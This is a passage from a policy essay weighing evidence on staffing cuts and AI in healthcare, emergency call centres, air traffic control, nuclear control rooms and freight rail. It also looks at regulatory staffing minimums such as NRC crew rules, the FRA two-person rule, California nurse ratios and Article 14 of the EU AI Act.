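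Lack of time to watch patients is a plausible reason for the extra deaths. One in four nurses in the wider European project said they had no time to monitor patients properly, as Sermeus reported at the *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*.

### Queensland adds nurses

A study that follows hospitals through a change in staffing is more convincing than one that compares different hospitals at one moment. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required at least one nurse for every four patients by day and every seven at night on medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state, before the change and two years after it. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the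 minimum (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%) and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could be due to chance. Across the hospitals, having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death (1% to 14%), similar to the result in Europe.

The average workload fell from five patients per nurse to four in the 27 hospitals and stayed at six in the rest, according to India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. The researchers estimate that a change of one patient per nurse makes a difference of about 7%, but the gap that opened between the two groups of hospitals was about 17% (0.89 ÷ 1.07 = 0.83). Unless chance widened the gap, something besides the number of nurses must have helped the 27 hospitals, which the state did not choose at random. The workload figures are also rough, because only about a third of the nurses answered the first staffing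 survey and just over a quarter answered the second.

It is also a study of adding nurses, and removing them may not have exactly the opposite effect. For example, the first nurses to leave an understaffed ward may be the ones it needs most.

Both studies make it likely that cutting nurses increases patient deaths. The size of the effect is less certain than the matching figures of 7% suggest, partly because Linda Aiken worked on both studies. The savings from such cuts are also somewhat uncertain. India Medtoday reports an estimate that 167 extra staff cost Queensland about 33 million Australian dollars over two years, while shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about 69 million.

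### A phone that nobody picks up

Emergency call centres commonly measure their service by how fast they answer calls. San Francisco's was so short of staff that the city lowered its goal for calls answered within ten seconds from 90% to 85%, according to Stanford Law School's *911 Dispatchers*. Actual performance may have been better or worse than either goal. The lower goal is an example of a shifting baseline, because a centre that answers 86% of calls in time now meets the goal when it would previously have missed it.

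Vacancies can make waiting times rise suddenly. Suppose a centre receives 100 calls an hour at random moments, and each takes three minutes on average. These calls add up to five hours of talking every hour, so the centre needs more than five people to keep up. Telephone engineers use the Erlang C formula to calculate how long callers wait in such a queue.

| Call-takers on duty | Calls answered within 10 seconds | Average wait |
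|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 1 second |
| 9 | 94% | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 86% | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 29 seconds |
| 6 | 44% | 106 seconds |
| 5 | Almost none | Keeps growing |

Going from ten call-takers to nine adds about two seconds to the average wait, and going from seven to six adds more than a minute. Real centres will not match these numbers, because callers hang up, supervisors pick up phones and a single crash can produce a dozen calls at once. But the pattern holds for most queues. Call-takers need some idle time, and once a centre has used it up, each further loss of staff makes waits much longer.

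The same formula can show the difference between adding AI and using it to cut staff. Suppose an AI takes a fifth of the calls at a centre with eight call-takers. The call-takers would then answer 95% of the remaining calls within ten seconds, up from 86%. If the centre cut one post, the figure would be 89%, still better than before the AI. If it cut two, the figure would be about 75%, and callers who needed a person would be worse off than before.

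These figures slightly overstate the AI's benefit, because they assume that it handles its own calls well and that the calls left to staff are no longer than average. An AI will usually take the quick calls, which leaves staff with the longer ones. The figures also support the best reply to the slippery-slope argument, which is that the posts are already vacant. At a centre with only six call-takers, the AI would raise the share of calls answered in time from 44% to about 75%, a much bigger gain than at a well-staffed centre.

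### One controller doing two jobs

Air traffic control offers two well-documented accidents in which one person was covering work that two could have shared.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The other was working at two screens and was busy with a late arrival at a nearby airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that should have warned him. It had also shut off the main telephone lines, so a colleague in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The Zurich controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Their automatic collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, but they followed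 the controller. The cargo jet's crew also descended, following the instruction from their own system.

The German investigators' 2004 report listed the tolerance of single staffing among the underlying causes. The accident is therefore good evidence for concerns about leaving one person in charge. It is slightly awkward for the unions, however, because at the critical moment the person's instruction was wrong while the machine's was right.

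On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller was handling helicopters as well as the aeroplanes using the runways, two jobs that the tower could assign to different controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, in 2026, gave most weight to a helicopter route that the Federal Aviation Administration had placed too close to a landing path, and to heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also listed the workload of the combined position as a cause. The board found that the tower team had lost track of the situation and failed to warn either crew. A tower can combine positions even when it has no vacant posts, because the decision is about how to use the people on duty.

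Both accidents show how thin staffing causes harm, but not how much a second controller reduces the risk, because nobody investigates the thousands of quiet nights on which one person coped. Zurich's arrangement worked for years, then failed on a night when the alert and the telephones were also not working. A second controller, who would have seemed unnecessary on most nights, would have been most useful on that one.

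### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested what happens when a service adds AI and keeps its staff. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. During the visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a large language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

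Penda gave the AI tool to half of the clinicians at random, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped write it.

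These are real improvements in a service that needed them. The study's figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. The ratings were fairly subjective, since two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters also judged the written notes, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer ones, so part of the gain may be in the notes rather than the care.

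When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that chance could explain. Only about two in five answered.

A later trial at Penda was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. The AI again improved the notes. Better notes may do little for most patients, who would have recovered anyway. The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues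 estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Neither study is a case for fewer clinicians. In the first, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the AI, about a quarter more than the 13.0 minutes spent without it. A clinic that wanted the same improvement for the same number of patients would have needed more staff hours. In the later trial, consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have been temporary. The benefit also took management effort. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as clinicians who could not see them. The rate fell to 20% of visits, against 40% in the other group, only after Penda had made the tool more reliable and started coaching people to use it.

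An earlier version of the tool gives a rough idea of how much harmful advice the clinicians were stopping. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful AI advice in 115. The clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of these visits. If the advice had gone straight to patients, it would have reached them in all 115. The clinicians deserve only partial credit for the difference, since they made no AI-prompted change in 62% of all visits and may have avoided some bad advice by ignoring advice in general. The AI also removed a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 visits, so the clinician and AI together may well have been safer than the clinician alone. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

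### Half the readings, more of the cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial comes closest to testing the fourth premise, because it used AI to cut specialists' work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading supported by AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and they decided which women to call back.

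| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms.

Cancers that appear between one screening and the next are the more important test, because they include the ones that readers missed. In the team's results, published in early 2026, the rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI method narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of 20%.

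In the table, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Without AI, doctors would have found some of the other 65 at the next round, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Other cancers among the 65 might never have caused trouble. It will take more years of follow-up to tell these cases apart and to measure any effect on deaths.

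Even so, the trial is strong evidence against the idea that using AI to reduce human checking always makes a service worse. It was large and randomized, and it measured outcomes that matter to patients. The change it tested resembles going from two pilots to one, with software doing part of the second person's job.

Two features of the study limit its support for further staff cuts. It had no group with two radiologists and the AI, the comparison the European Cockpit Association would ask for, so it can't show how many more cancers a second radiologist would have found. Radiologists also kept reading mammograms without AI for the other group throughout, so any skill decay from years of lighter work would not have shown up.

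### From mammograms to conversations

The Swedish trial provides no direct evidence about an AI working alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It is even weaker evidence about language models. The mammography software performs one task on one kind of image, and developers can test it on large archives in which they already know who had cancer. It outputs only a score, so unlike a language model, it can't invent a treatment, misinterpret a question or reassure a patient in convincing prose.

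A language model that answered emergency calls would have to find out what was wrong before it could judge the urgency. In Kenya the clinical officers did this, questioning and examining the patient and typing up the findings for the AI. Most tests of medical language models skip this step by supplying a complete history, as *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out. Removing the clinician would therefore remove both the AI's main source of information and the person who checks its advice.

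The consequences of a miss differ too. If the software and the radiologist both overlook a woman's cancer, she will usually have another mammogram in about two years, and may notice a lump before then. If a call-taking agent mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the patient may die before anyone catches the error.

The Kenyan studies don't measure how patients fare after a language model replaces staff, because all of them kept the clinicians. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also covers clinics that kept their staff. At the two Nigerian clinics it describes, health workers still drafted a care plan for each patient before the AI commented on it. The American eating-disorders helpline planned to replace its staff with a chatbot, but took the chatbot down too quickly for anyone to learn much about outcomes. Utah may eventually provide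 better evidence, when its doctors stop approving every repeat prescription in advance. The state would learn most if it kept the full review for some patients chosen at random and compared how many in each group were hospitalised.

Until someone makes that kind of comparison, the case that a language model working alone would serve the public worse depends on indirect evidence, including the model's error rates and the bad advice that Kenyan clinicians did not pass on. Both are signs of risk, but neither shows how many patients were injured.

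### Steady, sudden or no decline

The harm from a first staffing cut depends on how quality changes as staff numbers fall. Every cut does some harm if quality falls steadily, but if quality holds up to a point and then drops, the early cuts are harmless and a later one is disastrous.

Aiken and colleagues arrived at the European figure of 7% per patient by fitting a model that assumes every additional patient has the same percentage effect, whether a nurse goes from four patients to five or from eleven to twelve. Suppose instead that extra patients made no difference up to eight per nurse, and that each one after that raised the odds of death by 14%. Going from four patients to twelve would then multiply the odds by 1.14⁴, or about 1.69. A steady 6.8% per patient over the same range gives 1.068⁸, which is also about 1.69. A hospital manager would draw opposite conclusions from the two patterns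 about adding a fifth patient, but a model of this kind can't be used to distinguish them.

The Queensland results are only modest evidence against the idea that care gets no safer below five patients per nurse. Deaths fell when hospitals went from five patients per nurse to four, but the confidence interval for the effect of a one-patient change comes close to no effect.

Answering times are more likely to rise sharply once staffing falls below some level, as the queue formula shows. Nobody can calculate that level without knowing how many calls a centre gets and how long they last, and it changes if either does. The formula also doesn't measure how many people die because of a wait, which depends on how many callers can safely wait a few minutes.

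In the Swedish trial, quality held or improved while radiologists' readings fell by almost half, from about two per woman to slightly more than one. The trial doesn't show what would happen to quality at the next step, in which no human would read low-risk women's scans.

A sudden decline in service would especially support the slippery-slope argument, because people who judged by the early cuts would underestimate the effect of later ones. In the call centre example, cutting call-takers one at a time from ten to six adds about 2, 6, 19 and then 77 seconds to the average wait. A manager who expected the last two cuts to be like the first two would greatly underestimate the added wait.

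To find out which pattern applies, researchers need to observe the same service at several staffing levels. In *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022) linked rosters to patient records in three hospitals and compared staffing and deaths by ward and day, allowing for lasting differences between wards. An emergency centre could do something similar with its hourly rosters and call logs. It would need to interpret the hours with the fewest staff carefully, because a flu outbreak or a storm can keep call-takers at home and increase calls at the same time.

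## Whether a minimum of human staff can hold

If a service can seem fine through several staff cuts and then get much worse after one more, a limit has to stop the cuts before anyone sees the damage. The third premise of the slippery-slope argument is that no dependable limit exists between the first cut and an AI working alone. The most obvious limit is a staffing floor. A law, licence or contract can set a binding minimum for the number of human staff or the role they play. Regulators can also require evidence before each cut, or proof that people could still run the service without the AI.

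### Twelve operators, six, then three

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum crews for reactor control rooms in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site during every shift. The minimum is a condition of the plant's licence, so a company that ignores it risks a fine or a shutdown. A plant can go below the minimum only if the NRC grants an exemption.

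NuScale, an American company, designs plants in which up to 12 small reactors share one control room. The 1983 rule would have required a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor. The NRC agreed to NuScale's request for six operators in total, and in 2021 it agreed to a later request for three. NuScale could also drop the separate shift technical advisor, an engineer whom the NRC had added to crews after Three Mile Island.

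The NRC explained its reasons in an evaluation that NuScale Power (2021) published with the staffing plan. Two three-person crews each worked through three difficult scenarios on a simulator. One scenario involved damage to a reactor core, and another affected all the reactors at once. The crews completed every task except an administrative job with no deadline, which one crew left unfinished while it dealt with a fault.

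Six successful runs are weak evidence by themselves, since a crew with a 39% chance of failing each scenario would still pass all six about one time in 20. All three operators were in the room when each scenario began, although the plan lets one be elsewhere on site. The design of the reactors is better evidence. After any of the standard accidents in the safety analysis, they cool themselves and need no help from operators for 72 hours. The NRC's approval applies only to designs that don't rely on operators in those accidents. In rarer accidents, one person must be able to take any necessary action from the control room.

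This was more a justified exception than an erosion of the minimum, because the operators NuScale removed would have had little to do in an emergency. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the NRC, also found the crew of three adequate in its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021). But the committee warned that the decision "could represent a strong precedent", and the rules have since moved in that direction.

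| Year | Step | Minimum crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Rule after Three Mile Island | An operator at the controls for each reactor, so up to 12 for NuScale |
| 2020 | NRC accepts NuScale's first plan | Six for up to 12 reactors |
| 2021 | NRC accepts NuScale's second plan | Three for up to 12 reactors |
| 2026 | Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors | The number in a plan that the NRC approves |
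| 2026 | Part 57, proposed for very small reactors | Possibly one for a whole fleet |

Under Part 53, an optional alternative to the older rules, companies can propose a crew and justify it with analysis instead of seeking an exemption, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). If a plant can control accidents without human action, its operators need only a general licence instead of individual ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. People must still monitor these reactors continuously and be able to shut them down immediately, under the federal regulation *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR). The rules for these plants now specify what staff must do instead of how many there must be. The NRC's proposed Part 57 would permit remote and autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could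 oversee a fleet.

It is uncertain whether the NuScale decision caused the later steps, even though the sequence looks very much like a slippery slope. Before NuScale applied, the NRC had already written in its guidance on exemptions that it expected automation and new designs to change the size of crews. A 2025 executive order also required it to rewrite its rules wholesale. Refusing NuScale's smaller crew might therefore have changed little. None of these steps lowers the minimum at an existing plant, and the NRC expects the savings from Part 57 to come mainly from fewer exemption requests and faster reviews.

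The same executive order told the NRC to shrink the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires and to send it only novel or noteworthy issues. The first fleet of reactors run by a single operator would presumably be novel enough to send to the committee, but the fifth might not be. By then the committee would also have fewer people to notice what had changed since the first.

### Two people on a freight train

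The United States had no federal minimum for train crews until 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed one in 2016, after the Lac-Mégantic disaster, but withdrew it in 2019 because accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA issued the current two-person rule three years later. Railroads sued, but in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them two to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, so the rule remains in force. The Trump administration, which had withdrawn the original proposal during Trump's first term, defended the rule, and the train drivers' union BLET gave it "full credit" for doing so.

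The rule has several exceptions. Small and medium-sized railroads that had already run one-person trains for at least two years may continue if they notify the FRA and meet some safety conditions. They can start new one-person services in the same way, as long as the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, as does any railroad that wants to begin carrying hazardous materials with one person. These railroads must submit a risk assessment, which the public can comment on for 60 days, and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. After approval, they must send the FRA safety data every year.

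The exceptions for existing one-person trains look more like a concession than a finding of safety, because they rest on past practice. The FRA first proposed to forbid one-person crews from carrying any hazardous materials. However, it also made the test for special approval stricter than in its draft, which required only that a change be "consistent with railroad safety". The minimum is most likely to weaken through the exception for smaller railroads, which can use it without proving equal safety. Annual reports are a condition of special approval, so the FRA may get the least information about the trains it has not examined closely.

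A fixed minimum of staff can also protect less if the work grows. Some American freight trains are now nearly three miles long, and a crew of two has further to walk to reach a fault on one of these than on a short train.

### One nurse for every five patients

California sets its minimum for nurses as a ratio, so the number required rises with the number of patients. Since 2004, hospitals have needed at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. General medical and surgical wards needed at least one for every six patients at first, and one for every five from 2005. State inspectors enforce the ratios and can fine hospitals that break them.

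Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger tried to postpone the change from six patients per nurse to five, but the nurses' union took the state to court and won. In December 2020, when Covid patients were filling the hospitals, the state offered temporary waivers that let an intensive care nurse care for three patients, and ended them within months. The exception was justified because the emergency was real and the old ratio came back.

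A staffing ratio protects only the jobs it covers. A hospital could keep all its nurses and dismiss the assistants who help them, leaving each nurse with more to do for the same five patients. Still, a ratio suits AI better than a minimum headcount, because a limit on how many AI calls or vehicles one person may supervise would prevent an employer from keeping the same staff and doubling each person's load.

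### A duty to have oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate emergency calls, but sets no minimum number of staff. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National authorities enforce these duties and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

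The duties for emergency-call systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, which are covered by the EU's aviation rules.

A duty to have oversight doesn't specify how many people must provide it. An emergency centre might assign one supervisor to five AI lines, later to ten and then to twenty, and call the oversight effective each time. At some point this would plainly be false, because nobody can follow twenty emergencies at once. But the centre is the first to judge where that point is, and an inspector who disagrees has to show that the supervisor can't cope.

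Article 14 does set a minimum number of people for one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. EU lawmakers could therefore have set a minimum for emergency calls too. A single number would hardly suit both a village dispatch office and a centre that covers a capital city, but a ratio could have allowed for the difference.

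Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

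This is a firmer limit than Article 14 because it names tasks that AI may not do, and it directly forbids the last step of the slope. It does less to prevent the earlier steps. The law sets no maximum number of clients per therapist, so one therapist could approve AI-written treatment plans for 500 people. It also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company might avoid the law by calling its chatbot a wellness coach. And it doesn't require anyone to keep a service open. A charity like the eating-disorders association NEDA could still close its staffed helpline, even if it couldn't legally offer an AI therapist in its place.

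### Permission that can run out

A regulator can also use evidence to decide where the cuts stop. Before the first cut, it would measure how well the original crew performs with the new equipment, and each smaller crew would have to match that result. The employer would publish its outcomes and automatically have to restore the old crew after a set number of bad ones. Permission for a cut would expire after a fixed period unless the employer proved its case again, so the cut would end if the regulator did nothing.

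Parts of this scheme already exist. The FRA compares one-person trains with two-person trains, and Utah's trial of AI prescriptions has phases, monthly reports and an agreement that expires after a year. Europe refused to allow reduced cockpit crews, which shows that a regulator can enforce an evidence test against large companies. The reactor committee recommended starting above the minimum by adding an independent engineer to NuScale's crew until the plant had gained experience with several reactors.

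The automatic trigger is the hardest part to design. Suppose a service that averaged ten serious errors a year cuts its crew, and must restore the original crew after any year with 16 or more. Even if the cut did no harm, chance alone would set off the trigger in about 5% of years. If the cut doubled the errors, the trigger would have an 84% chance of going off in the first year. If the cut raised them by a quarter, the chance would be only about 19% in the first year and 66% over five years. Fatal airline accidents are too rare for such a trigger, so a regulator would have to count something more common, such as how often a resting pilot takes too long to return.

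This kind of limit can erode if the baseline shifts. According to *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* in Communications of the ACM, a nuclear plant that wants to use AI in a safety-related task must get the NRC's approval or document that this would have no more than a minimal effect on the accidents in its safety analysis. Under the regulation, the baseline for each change is the plant's safety report "as updated", which can include earlier changes. Other licence limits restrict this erosion, but a regulator who wanted to prevent it would also compare the plant with the original report.

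The employer usually also collects the data, and may count an AI error as a caller's mistake. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem, but they can't help if the former operators have found other jobs by the time the trigger goes off. To make the trigger credible, the regulator would have to require a trained reserve of operators for as long as the permission is provisional.

### Running the service without the AI

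A limit on capacity would let an employer cut staff only if the remaining people could still run the service with the AI switched off. In the earlier example of an emergency centre with 100 calls an hour, seven call-takers working without the AI would answer 71% of calls within ten seconds, and six would answer only 44%. If the regulator required 70% in a drill, the centre could cut one of its original eight call-takers but not two.

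The drill would have to reproduce difficult conditions. An inspector could choose a busy shift without warning and include recruits who have never worked without the AI. The reactor committee recommended that NuScale practise handling confusing partial failures of its computer interface as well as complete ones. A partial failure may be harder to handle, because operators first have to work out which displays they can trust.

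Drills without the AI can become less rigorous even if the rules stay the same. A manager may schedule them for quiet mornings, pick the best crew or postpone them during a staff shortage, when the result would matter most. Switching off the AI on a live emergency line would also make some callers wait longer. A centre could use recorded calls and actors instead, though staff would know that nobody was in danger.

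What staff need to be able to do depends on whether the service can stop. Part 53 requires reactor operators to be able to shut a reactor down, which is much easier than running it by hand. Oil drilling is an intermediate case. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes research at the institute NORCE on a method that puts an automated drilling system into a temporary safe state when something unexpected happens, so that the operator has time to understand the problem before taking control. Havtil gives no measurements of how well this works. An emergency line has no similar state, so its staff need to be able to do the whole job.

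### "The floor would keep a worse service"

A legal minimum of human staff can prevent an improvement. If Swedish law had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, it would have ruled out the arrangement that found more cancers with about half the readings. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many American drivers, twice persuaded California's legislature to require a human driver on board driverless lorries, and that the governor vetoed both bills. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. If driverless lorries prove safer, such laws would lead to avoidable deaths for as long as they lasted.

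Defenders of staffing minimums can reply that a minimum may allow exemptions for employers with good evidence, as the train rule does. A mistaken minimum would then delay staff cuts rather than prevent them. This reply is good if employers can gather the evidence while they keep the staff, as the Swedish researchers did. But if the only convincing evidence would come from running the service with fewer people, the minimum would stop employers from gathering it. A regulator could solve this by permitting small trials.

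Staffing minimums also cost money that an employer might spend on other safety measures. The railroads complained that the FRA had ignored the wages they would save with one-person crews. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the court gave these savings little weight, partly because the FRA might still approve such crews. But a railroad that never gets approval loses the savings. The second crew member's wage could pay for track inspections, and if those prevented more accidents than the second crew member did, the minimum would make the railway less safe, though a railroad that saved the wage would not have to spend it on inspections.

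### "The floor protects jobs"

Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, was complaining about jobs and pay when he told Mills Rodrigo that the union would resist technology whose purpose is "simply to automate and eliminate labor costs" unless workers shared in the gains. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, the National Taxpayers Union, which supported the railroads in court, accuses the FRA of using safety as a pretext. It argues that one-person crews run safely and that no substantial data shows a need for two.

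The objection is somewhat persuasive against the train rule. The FRA cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. Most trains had crews of at least two during those years, so the rise is weak evidence that one-person crews would be less safe. The dissenting judge also thought the FRA had failed to connect these accidents with crew size.

The FRA had better evidence about particular tasks. A second person can set a hand brake, help clear a crossing for an ambulance or care for a colleague who falls ill. One former driver described a conductor who ran out onto the front of the engine to warn a small child off the track after the horn and bell had failed. Such stories can't show how many lives a second person saves in a year, but they identify work that the automatic braking system doesn't do.

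The court did not think the FRA had to wait for accident statistics. It quoted an earlier judgment: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." When nobody has good data, the side with the burden of proof usually loses, and the train rule puts that burden on railroads that want special approval. This seems fair for rare disasters, because the railroad saves the money while people beside the track bear much of the risk. A union's interest in jobs and a railroad's interest in saving on wages are reasons to check the evidence each presents, but they don't make that evidence false.

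### "Nobody is available to hire"

A minimum staffing rule cannot produce trained people. If a law required ten call-takers on duty and a centre had only six, the centre would have to break the law or stop answering the phones. Banning AI until the centre reached ten, which could take years, would leave more callers waiting.

NuScale's staffing plan allows a crew to fall below three people for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided that the plant acts immediately to fill the gap. A time-limited exception like this could be useful elsewhere. It works well when someone falls ill, but not when 40% of posts have been empty for years, as in New Orleans.

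During a long shortage, it makes more sense to apply the minimum to the posts a city funds than to the people on duty. The city could start using AI at once, but it couldn't use a shorter queue as a reason to abolish the vacant posts or spend their wages elsewhere. The rule wouldn't fill the posts, and a city might advertise them half-heartedly at low pay, but the rule would at least prevent the temporary use of AI from quietly becoming the first staff cut. Requiring the city to publish the number of vacancies every few months would help voters see whether it was trying to fill them.

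### Refusing the first cut

The third premise is false as a general claim. The US minimum crew requirement for existing reactors has been in force since 1983, and California's nurse ratios have remained in place despite a governor's opposition and a pandemic. A narrower version of the premise is still plausible. Regulators can keep a minimum for old plants while writing different rules for new ones, and most AI services are new. Duties such as those in Article 14 may keep a person working alongside the AI without ensuring that there are enough people to be useful.

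Minimum staffing rules vary in how dependable they are. A rule with a 5% chance of repeal each year has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, and one with a 1% chance has about an 82% chance. Refusing the first cut has a similar weakness, because an official who refuses reduced cockpit crews today can't bind whoever has the job in 2040. But refusal preserves the full crew and the junior posts in which future operators learn, while even a cut under a good rule loses some of that spare capacity.

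The case for refusal is therefore stronger when an error could kill many people, such errors are too rare to count, and a staffing cut would take years to reverse. Reduced crews on large airliners meet the first two conditions, and would meet the third once airlines had trained fewer pilots for long enough. The case for allowing AI under a limit is stronger for duplicate crash calls in New Orleans, where staff can count the mistakes and switch off the tool, and where refusal would leave some callers unanswered. It is also stronger for document searches at Diablo Canyon, as long as the licensed crew stays the same and workers still open the original documents.

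A credible limit for an emergency centre would protect the funded posts, set an expiry date for permission to use the AI, and require regular drills without it. The city should agree to these terms before the AI takes its first call. If the city refuses, its promise to stop at a small cut deserves little trust, and the case against the first cut becomes much stronger.
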